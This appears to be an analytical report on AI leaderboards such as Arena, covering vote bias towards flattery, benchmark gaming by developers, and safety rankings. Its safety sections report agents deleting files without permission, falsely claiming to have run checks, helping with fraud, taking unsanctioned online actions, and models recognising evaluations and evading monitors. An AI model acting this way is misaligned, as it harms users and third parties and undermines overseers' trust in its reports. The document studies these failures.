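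In 12,759 Arena contests, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable in the rest. This 8.6-point gap is modest, and some of it is harmless, since it includes agreement with correct factual claims, where the gap was 14.2 points. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships it was 23.4 points, which suggests that voters often preferred the model that agreed with them. The gap was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8).

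The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group with more than 100 cases, and the margin of error at 100 cases would be about 13 points. The two answers usually came from different models, so the agreeable one may also have been better in other ways. In a separate dataset, whose organizers recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, the gap for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on the judges and their task, and arenas may attract less demanding judges because anyone can take part.

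Even if voters do favour flattery, they may not be the main reason models flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on people's preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. At least 92% of the models' final sycophancy was already present before that stage, when they had learned only from ordinary text and example conversations. This is good evidence against blaming votes alone, at least for small models like these. The rankings could still contribute, because a developer chasing votes can also choose example conversations that voters would like.

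The evidence on confident errors is thinner. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes, but researchers had written the answers for the test. Caoui estimated that, compared with a neutral tone, Arena voters disliked tentative answers four to five times as much as assertive ones. A tentative answer would therefore win about 45% of decisive contests against an otherwise identical neutral one. Even if voters weren't fooled by errors, a model that admits doubt whenever it has reason to would lose votes to one that never does. Caoui's analysis has no record of which answers were correct.

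Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, says it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes it examined. One voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI doesn't explain how it picked or judged the votes, and the figure is hard to believe as a general error rate. If each judgement was a choice between two answers, random voting would have produced about 50% disagreement, yet Caoui found that votes clearly track models' benchmark scores.

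### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025 Meta went further in selecting for votes by entering a model on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, that differed from the one it released. After users questioned the result, Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version of Maverick to the ranking, and changed its rules.

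The variant had the traits that votes tend to favour. In Caoui's comparison of nine Meta models, it wrote the longest answers, used tables most often, chose the simplest words and had the most positive tone. In an example from Surge AI, it answered a question about the time with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for tone and emojis as well as formatting, the variant dropped in rank.

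Style probably wasn't the experimental variant's only advantage over the released Maverick. Caoui estimated that voters still preferred the variant after accounting for length, formatting and tone. Meta may also have improved the content of the variant's chat answers, or the measures may have missed aspects of style that voters liked. Either way, adopters who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a different model from the one that earned it.

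Meta had many private variants to choose from. The case is a clear but unusual example of a developer building for the score. Most developers release the model they enter, so there is no second version to compare it with, and selection for votes is harder to see.

### Training on arena data

A developer can also train directly on what arena users have asked and preferred. To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, each time on about 166,000 examples, with arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of them. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

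GPT-4o compared each model's answers on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, with those from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, far more than luck could explain on a set of 500 questions. General knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena and may be overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test.

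That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and training on open-ended conversation might not raise a model's score even if it made the model more useful to everybody. A better comparison would have used open-ended questions from people who don't visit Arena. The judge was also a language model with stylistic biases, and each mix had only one training run.

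Arena's data are valuable to developers partly because its users' questions recur. Cohere's models received questions from Arena in December 2024, and 7.3% of those questions came up again word for word in January. The users also have particular interests. One published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Since July 2025 Arena has limited how often a very common question can count, which removes about a tenth of votes, but a developer can still learn what sort of question to expect.

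Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, state that Google also trained its Gemma models on arena conversations to raise their scores. To simulate a subtler advantage, they trained one copy of a Mistral model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had both GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies. GPT-4o chose each copy about equally often, while Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time. A ranking can thus favour models that resemble its judges, even if the developers never see the test questions.

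### Research built around benchmarks

Rankings also influence what researchers choose to work on. A result on a well-known benchmark is easy to explain and compare, so a method that improves a benchmark score is easier to publish than one that solves a problem no benchmark measures.

Concern about this predates today's chatbots. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster, 2021) found that from 2015 to 2020, machine-learning researchers working on a given task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and that a small number of elite institutions had created many of the most used ones. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) argued that a method can look superior because it suits the tasks that a popular benchmark happens to include.

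In a small example of such a lottery, method A beats method B by 3 points on each of two tasks and loses by 2 points on each of three others. The two methods tie on average across all five tasks. But there are ten ways to build a benchmark from only three of the tasks, and A would win on three of those benchmarks and B on seven. Once researchers settle on one of the ten, they will tend to extend the method that won, and the other may never get the same attention.

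More recent evidence on research choices is mostly indirect. Singh and colleagues say that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding, and language researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* described pressure to compare their work with top models. Neither source shows what researchers would have studied otherwise, or how often reviewers reject a paper for lacking a high score.

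Arena's influence shows more concretely in the design of newer benchmarks. Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers often use automatic tests in which one model judges another. The makers of these tests commonly cite agreement with Arena as evidence that they work. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard partly because it has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an automatic judge's bias towards long answers by predicting what it would prefer if both answers were the same length. As part of its evidence that this was an improvement, the paper reported that correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena itself wasn't yet adjusting for length. Researchers who use these automatic tests may therefore be working towards the tastes of Arena's voters, even if they never look at Arena.

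Published data also attract research. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Caoui, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* all drew on Arena's votes or questions. Caoui calls these data a rare window into what consumers want, because companies usually keep their usage records private. Researchers therefore know a great deal about what Arena's visitors like and much less about what nurses or accountants like.

### The case for shared targets

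Concentrating on the same benchmarks can be useful. If every team chose its own test, each could pick one that flattered its method, and nobody could tell which claims to believe. Developers already report benchmark results under different conditions, such as giving their models different numbers of worked examples. Caoui therefore used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. A common benchmark also lets a small team show how its work compares with a large company's, even if the team lacks the company's reputation.

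The gains also extend beyond the tests. The better models stayed ahead on Recht and colleagues' new version of ImageNet, so years of competition on one dataset had produced real progress in recognizing images. For language models, Caoui estimated from Arena votes that the average user's benefit from the available models grew by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Given a survey estimate that Americans valued the technology at $98 a month, that growth is worth an extra $37 to $53 a month. Greater intelligence, as measured by benchmarks and similar features, accounted for 61% of the gain overall and 71% in coding.

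By this estimate, much of the rest came from tone, readability and formatting. Some of that is useful, since a well-placed table can save a reader several minutes. But the estimate uses votes to measure benefit, so an answer that won by flattering someone also counts as an improvement. The defence of arena rankings depends on how often people would still prefer the winning answer after acting on it.

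### Telling focus from crowding

An experiment could separate style from substance by showing randomly chosen voters the same answer with and without bold text, or the same facts at different lengths, and asking them a week later whether the answer had helped. If plainer versions lost the vote but helped just as much, developers who select for formatting would be wasting their effort. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting.

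Judging whether too many researchers work on one problem requires a different comparison, between what one more team would add there and what it would add elsewhere. Suppose a popular problem and a neglected one are equally important. Each team has an independent 20% chance of solving the popular one, but only a 5% chance of solving the neglected one, which has fewer tools and less data. With n teams already on the popular problem, another adds

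0.2 × 0.8ⁿ

to the chance that somebody solves it. The seventh team adds 5.2 percentage points, so it is still in the right place. The eighth adds 4.2 and would do more good on the neglected problem. It may join the crowd anyway, because its own chance of success is four times as high there. Teams that share their methods can help each other, which would raise the number worth having, so a crowded benchmark isn't proof of waste.

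Arena's data could be used to test whether rankings redirect effort usefully. In November 2025 Arena introduced leaderboards for eight groups of occupations, including law and medicine, and it can sort earlier votes into the same groups. If developers respond to what Arena ranks, their models' progress in those fields should have sped up more since then than in fields without a leaderboard. Doctors and lawyers could also test the same models on their own cases. Faster progress on both measures would suggest that developers had focused their effort usefully, but if progress sped up only on Arena, they had probably mainly learned to please its voters.

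## Safety properties that the rankings leave out

Developers who optimize for a ranking may neglect whatever it doesn't measure. Most AI leaderboards don't measure whether a model deletes files without asking, helps a fraudster, or claims to have run checks that it never ran. These failures matter to users, and some, such as helping a fraudster, also hurt people who never chose to use a model.

### Ranked and unranked work

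The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employee with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of the results. A bonus for measured results makes the employee work harder on the measured tasks. If effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, the bonus also draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. For example, teachers paid by pupils' test scores might drill the tested skills and neglect creative thinking. In such cases a fixed salary can be better than a bonus.

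An AI developer faces a similar choice. Suppose it has ten units of effort, spends e₁ on work that a leaderboard ranks and e₂ on safety work that the leaderboard ignores, and earns

payoff = a√e₁ + b√e₂

Here a and b are the rewards for the two kinds of work, and the square roots make returns diminish. The reward b isn't zero, because customers, employees and regulators already care about safety. The developer earns most when a little more effort would pay equally well in either place, which happens when

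e₁/e₂ = a²/b²

If a and b are both 1, the developer spends 5 units each on ranked work and safety work. If investors start to care more about rank and a rises to 2, the ratio becomes 4 to 1, so ranked work gets 8 units and safety work drops from 5 to 2, although the reward for safety hasn't changed.

| Situation | Ranked work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, 10 units of effort | 5 | 5 |
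| Reward for ranked work doubles | 8 | 2 |
| It doubles, and the budget grows to 25 units | 20 | 5 |
| It doubles, and a law requires 4 units of safety work | 6 | 4 |
| It doubles, and customers double the reward for safety | 5 | 5 |

The drop to 2 units depends on the fixed budget. If success on the leaderboard brings in enough money to raise the budget to 25 units, safety work returns to 5 units, though its share of the budget falls from half to a fifth. Safety work also doesn't drop if the developer can buy any amount of effort at a constant price, because it then buys safety work until another unit isn't worth the price, whatever the reward for ranked work. The theory therefore predicts neglect only when a resource is scarce. Money may not be scarce, but experienced researchers and time in the last weeks before a launch probably are. Five units may also no longer be enough, since an agent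 that can run a company's servers needs more testing than a model that drafts emails.

Ranked work can also affect safety directly. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, might improve it. If each unit of ranked work does half as much for safety as a unit of dedicated safety work, doubling a lowers the total from 7.5 to 6, a much smaller loss. But ranked work might reduce safety, perhaps because a more capable agent can do more damage. If each unit undoes a quarter of a unit of safety work, the same doubling lowers the total from 3.75 to zero.

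The law in the table would reduce the developer's payoff by only 2.4%, because its last units of ranked work added little to that payoff. A law that required one unit would change nothing. Customers could restore the even split by doubling what they pay for safety, but they can only pay for safety they can see.

### Risk documentation on Hugging Face

Leading developers rarely publish how they divide their effort, so the evidence for this kind of neglect is indirect. One visible piece of safety work is describing a model's risks, biases and limitations, which Hugging Face encourages developers to do on the model card, the page that introduces the model. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) examined 456,545 models that were ready for use in June 2024, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed". Only 2.2% of the models had any description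 of risks, while 15.9% had an evaluation.

They then examined 789 models that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking that ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and combined six benchmarks. Of these models, 8.7% documented risks. Models with an average score one standard deviation higher had 53.4% lower odds of doing so, which would put their chance at about 4.3%, compared with 8.7% for a typical entrant.

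This comparison controls for many factors, including the model's size, age, likes and amount of training data, the developer's team size and number of models, the activity on the project, and how many times the model was submitted. Controlling for size affects what the result means because larger models usually score higher and, in this sample, were also more likely to have their risks documented. The lower odds therefore apply to models that scored well for their size, as a model might if its developer had tuned it for the benchmarks.

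The estimate is fragile because only about 69 of the 789 models had risk documentation, and the researchers used them to estimate the effects of 24 factors at once. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per factor. With fewer than three, a handful of unusual models can change the result. Even if the method is sound, the reported p-value implies a range of roughly 26% to 71% lower odds. The 789 models were also 11% of the leaderboard's complete entries, because the researchers kept only models with public training data, which many large companies don't release.

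Among the leaderboard's entrants, 8.7% had documented risks, slightly more than the 7.9% in the wider sample of 7,092 models with public training data. In that wider sample, models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having documented risks as models without one. Among the leaderboard's entrants, however, high scores went with less risk documentation.

These findings don't measure how safe the models were. Chakraborti and colleagues didn't judge whether the documentation was adequate, and a developer can document a dangerous model thoroughly or release a harmless one without comment. The leaderboard also may not have caused the missing documentation, since people who enjoy competing for scores may already dislike writing it. Comparing the same developers' model cards before and after they joined the leaderboard would better test whether it had an effect.

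### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when developers train models for approval. They used two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers, and chose between competing versions. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions, and in some runs also on the audience's written reasons for choosing them.

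| Setting | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The deception increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is relative to the starting rate. If 2 posts in 100 contained disinformation at first, that increase would bring the number to just under 6. Populist rhetoric is more a matter of political taste than of safety.

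The experiment resembles an arena leaderboard in that a developer who trains on arena votes, or keeps whichever version gets the most votes, also rewards what people prefer on reading two answers, and people who can't check a claim sometimes prefer a false one. But exaggeration is more useful in a sales pitch than in most answers on Arena, where the voter asked the question and usually wants a correct answer. The experiment's audience also consisted of language models, and its approval was the only reward, whereas commercial developers also train for accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that approval is harmful when it is the only target, but it can't show how much harm a ranking adds when developers have other targets too. Yang and colleagues found that training small models on people's preferences added little to the models' flattery.

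### Safety scores that track ability

One remedy is to rank models on safety too. The Open LLM Leaderboard did this to a small extent, since one of its six benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Even so, models with higher overall scores tended to have less documentation of their risks.

Ren and colleagues had already questioned such benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of ability, then measured how closely results on many safety benchmarks correlated with that score. For TruthfulQA, the correlation was about 0.8. Two rankings with that correlation put roughly 80% of pairs of models in the same order, so a safety leaderboard based on TruthfulQA would largely have repeated the ability rankings. Developers could climb it by building bigger models, without any work on safety.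 Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting this kind of general progress as progress in safety. Results differed on other benchmarks. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, for example, more capable models were rated more dangerous.

A safety benefit still counts if it comes from greater ability. Someone who asks a medical question is safer with a model that knows the answer. But this is a point in favor of better models more than of rankings, since developers already had good reason to make models more knowledgeable.

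Later benchmarks are meant to test behaviour that ability doesn't guarantee. Feedbagel's *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* summarizes a test in which agents could meet a performance target by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. Across 40 scenarios, the 12 models' violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a strong reasoner that has since been superseded, had the highest rate, which suggests that greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

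*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios involving conflicting instructions, simulated tools and escalating conversations. Models that did well in one category, such as honesty, tended to do well in others, such as not manipulating people. That could mean that good training improves many kinds of behaviour at once, so ranking models on one would help improve the rest. It could also mean that general ability explains all the scores, which was Ren and colleagues' concern. Comparing the scores with a separate measure of ability would help distinguish between these explanations.

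### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, covers failures that ordinary votes can easily miss. It scores models on unauthorized actions (doing something the user didn't ask for), false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source), and deceptive completion (falsely claiming to have finished the task). Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and reported that newer generations did better, although even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

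In its announcement, Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, and a reader could easily mistake them for the top three. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena probably picked the best model from each of three companies.

Using real sessions is a strength, because models are less likely to behave as though they are being tested. But serious failures are rare, so even 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model if split evenly, may be too few to distinguish similar models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study in which a language model judged 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. If two models on the index failed in 2% and 2.5% of sessions, the gap would be only about 1.4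 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. A failure as serious as wiping a company's database, if it happened once in 10,000 sessions, would have a 72% chance of not appearing in a model's 3,300.

The order also depends on how Arena defines a failure. Four days after the launch, Arena redefined a separate measure of agents' command-line errors. The old version, like the old steerability score, gave no credit to models that made no mistakes. The change shifted many models' scores, although the models hadn't changed. A new definition of an unauthorized action could reorder the Alignment Index in the same way.

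Readers also have to look for the index, because Arena lists it separately from its agent rankings for coding, chat and other work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) drew on more than a million sessions and 69 models by November 22, and put Claude Fable 5.2 first by 107 points. Someone choosing from that table alone would see nothing about unauthorized actions. An earlier Fable model came ninth for alignment in October, but the two results cover different models, so they don't show that the best coding agent is less safe than its rivals.

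### Willingness to help with harm

The Alignment Index mostly measures failures that hurt a model's own user. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a different ranking, of how often agents help a user hurt others. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), describes the method. Arena picked 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involve cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and a model should refuse them. Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open models, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other models judge whether the agent had really helped.

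The agents helped in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. These differences are far larger than those between the leading models on Arena's text ranking, so this order could help a buyer who cares about misuse.

A single rate still doesn't show how consistently a model refuses, or at what point. MiniMax's model helped at least once in five runs on 68.3% of the requests. If every run had carried the same independent chance of refusal, the figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some requests quite reliably and others hardly at all. A persistent fraudster needs only one success, so 68.3% is the relevant figure for that threat. Agents that began by using a tool went on to help 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases,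 an agent refused only after taking some action, which a score based on the final answer would miss.

Arena calls the ranking a preview and hasn't yet run this test on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a ranking built only on dangerous requests. Readers need to consider such a ranking alongside a measure of usefulness, or developers could improve their rank by making models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

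### What a safety ranking would reward

The blogger fargento, in *The missing column*, argues that showing even a crude alignment score beside the usual benchmarks when a model comes out would help, because developers would start to compete on it and researchers would build better versions. The effort model partly supports this argument. Suppose a developer splits ten units of effort among ranked ability, which has a reward of 2, and two kinds of safety work, which have a reward of 1 each. Ability gets 6.7 units and each kind of safety work gets 1.7. If a new ranking doubles the reward for one kind of safety work, that kind rises to 4.4 units and total safety work rises from 3.3 to 5.6, but the unranked kind falls by a third, to 1.1.

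Whether that is an improvement depends on what the ranking omits. Fewer false claims of success would be welcome, but not if developers achieved this by testing less for rare disasters. Different organizations also mean different things by alignment. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index based on the EU's AI Act, European human-rights case law and the group's own tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 70 points on it, a B, although its component scores include a 49 and a 93. An average like this lets a developer make up for a serious weakness by improving where its model is already strong.

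Models may also behave better when they detect a test. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* contrasts OpenAI's public description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's most aligned model with the narrower claim that it scored higher than its predecessor, Sol, on one measure. It adds that Astra is good at recognizing evaluations and evading monitors, so a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built test environments that imitate a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models there considered much less often whether they were being tested. Arena's live sessions may also reduce the problem. But if developers compete for rank on any of these tests, they have a reason to keep model versions that pass, including those that pass only because they recognize the test.

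### Safety work outside the rankings

The most serious objection is that leaderboards were never meant to secure safety. Flying is safe even though airlines don't compete on a public crash ranking, because regulators, manufacturers and insurers insist on safety. If developers' testing, the law and careful buyers make AI safe in the same way, it may not matter much that the rankings leave safety out.

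Developers look for failures that no leaderboard rewards them for finding. Anthropic (2026) described misbehaviour that its researchers had deliberately tried to provoke in AI agents that summer. Governments also test models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, UK AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise. Most of these actions came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple from one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that testing outside the rankings finds serious problems, but it is less reassuring about prevention, because the actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

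The EU's AI Act largely exempts open-source AI from strict requirements on evaluation and reporting. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024), an earlier version of the study of Hugging Face, notes that one of the Act's recitals instead encourages open-source developers to document their models. The 2.2% figure can't show whether that encouragement works, because the researchers collected their data only two days after the date on the Act. They had expected fear of liability to make companies document their models more thoroughly than other developers did. Companies were no more likely to do so in the wider sample, and less likely among the leaderboard's entrants.

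Buyers can also insist on safety, and companies such as DoorDash keep records of their own evaluations. Buyers have the most reason to prevent failures that hurt them. A company whose agent deletes its files will notice and may switch models, but it loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger commit fraud. Purchasing rules are therefore likely to do more to prevent the failures in the Alignment Index than those in Arena's December ranking, whose victims aren't customers and depend on the law or developers' restraint for protection.

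These channels weaken the claim that developers neglect whatever a leaderboard omits. Developers might still do more safety work if rank mattered less, because that work often uses the same staff and computers as work to improve rank. The best evidence would be developers' records of the staff hours and computing time spent on safety testing before each launch. If those amounts fell when a rival was about to take first place and recovered when the race was less close, the ranking would be a likely cause.

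## Ranking designs meant to reduce herding

Leaderboard operators can try to reduce herding by changing what they show readers or how they calculate rankings. The right change depends on the cause. Collecting more votes makes a model less likely to rank first by chance, but it doesn't help a law firm whose needs differ from the average voter's. Most of the proposals also remove information that some readers could use.

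### Ties instead of a strict order

The simplest remedy for noise is to give models the same rank when the votes can't separate them. In 2024, Chatbot Arena did this by setting a model's rank to one plus the number of models that were statistically better, according to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024). Under that rule, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have shared first place in September 2026, and nobody would have paid double just for a higher rank. Accounts of Arena's current practice conflict. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, March 2026) says Arena doesn't allow ties, while *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, June 2026) says it displays them.

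Readers lose little when a leaderboard ranks two models as tied. Given the two models' margins of error, Fable's 2-point lead meant there was roughly a 73% chance that voters really preferred it. The tie hides that, but few readers would regret missing a model that wins 50.3% of its contests.

The 2024 rule can rank a model higher because it has few votes, and therefore a wide margin of error. Suppose the leader scores 1507, give or take 5, and two other models both score 1490. The one with a margin of 4 points ranks below the leader, while the one with a margin of 25 ties for first because its true score could be as high as 1515. Showing each model's full range of plausible ranks avoids this, since the uncertain model's range would also extend far down the list.

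Sorting models into tiers could also shift competition between developers to the tier cutoffs instead of ending it. If buyers consider every model in the top tier and none below it, a developer just below the cutoff has a strong reason to train its model specifically to score higher on the leaderboard. None of these studies measured whether ties or tiers change which models people choose.

### When copies of a model pay

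Submitting the same model several times can improve its rank in a strict order, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score. Ranking models as tied when their margins of error overlap would weaken this tactic, since the margins of identical copies usually overlap.

Suppose n developers each have one model, and all the models are equally good. Each developer has a 1/n chance of first place. If one of them submits k copies, its chance becomes

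k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, that is 10% for one copy, 25% for three and 53% for ten.

Hays and colleagues prove that submitting copies of a model can benefit its developer even if all voters share the same tastes and the Bradley–Terry model describes them perfectly. A copy gives the developer another chance at lucky votes, which always helps. It also adds a competitor, which can raise or lower the original's score. With enough models and enough votes per pair, the benefit of another chance outweighs any harm from the added competitor, provided the model has a real but uncertain chance of leading a ranking that its developer cares about.

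Their remedy is a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer has to rank its own models, and the leaderboard then calculates

corrected score = lowest score among the model itself and those its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and names copy 1 as the better one. If copy 1 scores 1490 and copy 2 scores 1510, copy 2 drops to 1490. If the scores are reversed, neither changes. The developer's best score is always copy 1's, so a lucky score on copy 2 doesn't help unless the developer can predict it. The operator doesn't need to detect copies, which would be hard without access to the models' inner workings.

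The guarantee is approximate because a copy still changes the competition. With enough models and enough votes per pair, the most a developer can gain by submitting anything other than one copy of each of its models becomes arbitrarily small. This holds however developers rank their own models in their submissions. If they rank them correctly, the correction also never increases the largest error among the scores.

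Hays and colleagues tested You-Rank-We-Rank in simulations that treated Arena's published scores on January 1, 2026, as the models' true scores. Under the usual rule, a single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest in rankings such as coding and expert questions, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models on average. The best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had little room to rise. However, going from third to first may be worth more than going from 40th to 32nd. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain was about zero, though a few models still rose by around two places. Its rankings were also more accurate than the usual rule's, unless developers put about as many pairs of their own models in the wrong order as there were models on the leaderboard.

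These simulations covered a single round of submissions. On a live leaderboard, a developer could submit copies one after another, ranking each new copy first until one did well. A company hoping to lead the ranking of open models might also misreport its order, listing its open model above a slightly better closed one so that bad luck for the closed model couldn't lower the open model's standing. Applying the correction separately within each ranking removes that incentive, but two models could then appear in different orders on different lists.

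The basic rule can also hide a model's strength from readers. If a company ranks its expensive model above its cheap one, but votes put the cheap one at 1500 and the expensive one at 1480, the leaderboard shows both at 1480. The company might welcome that result. Hays and colleagues offer a version that ignores the developer's order once the votes clearly separate the models. Neither version limits private testing of variants that really differ, such as those Meta tried before Llama 4.

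### Benchmarks as elections

A developer can raise a model's rank on a benchmark by training it on the benchmark's questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare this to bribing voters. Each dataset in the benchmark acts as a voter that ranks the models, and training a model on a dataset moves it up that dataset's ranking. How many datasets a developer would need to train on depends on how the benchmark combines the rankings.

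Suppose a developer's model scores 45% on each of ten datasets and a rival scores 50% on each. If the model's score on one dataset rises to 100%, its average becomes 50.5% and it takes the lead. But the rival is still better on the other nine, so a rule that counts how many datasets each model wins would keep the rival first.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets each model would need to reach first place under four ranking rules. Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat every rival on at least half the datasets. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. The table gives the number for the median model on two benchmarks.

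| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest ranking method for a typical model to rig, but models already close to first place pose the greater risk. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach the top by training on five or fewer tasks under the average score, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority was therefore the strongest defence against these models. All the figures assume that training on a dataset gives a model a perfect score on it without lowering its other scores, so real manipulation would usually take more work.

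Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the way to rig a benchmark with the least effort is NP-hard when models are ranked by mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This hardness offers little protection in practice because standard software can solve the problem exactly for benchmarks of ordinary size.

Counting wins treats a 1-point advantage the same as a 40-point one. Mean win rate also depends on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats B on one dataset and B beats A on another, so they are tied. If model C is added and places between them on the first dataset and last on the second, A has three wins and B has two. C could be a weaker model from A's developer, so a rule that reduces the benefit of training on the test may also give developers more reason to submit extra models. Stanford's HELM originally used mean win rate, but its 2025 *Capabilities*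 leaderboard used average scores, partly because mean win rate depends on the other models.

### One list for people who disagree

Even with unlimited votes and no manipulation, a single score averages over people who want different things. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the majority's order, so someone in the minority who tries the top three gets their three least favourite models. The operator can't detect this problem from the pairwise results, because a different population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c would produce the same results.

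Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test for such lists. A list of the top k models passes if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f would make it pass.

They then simulated voters from the rankings in Arena's 20 largest question categories. The usual ranking failed for the top four and the top five when voters within a category mostly agreed, and for the top five alone when they agreed less. The proposed method passed for lists of every length. But it needs many comparisons from each voter and chooses them based on earlier answers, so an operator can't simply apply it to existing votes. A rank would also lose its usual meaning, since f would be in the top three even though 60% of users like it least.

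### Rankings for each group or user

An operator could instead publish separate rankings for each language or type of task. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings for a single language predicted that language's votes much better than the overall ranking did, but rankings for a single type of task were hardly better than the overall one. The researchers tested each ranking on the same votes that had produced it, sometimes as few as 50, which makes the rankings for less common languages look more accurate than they are.

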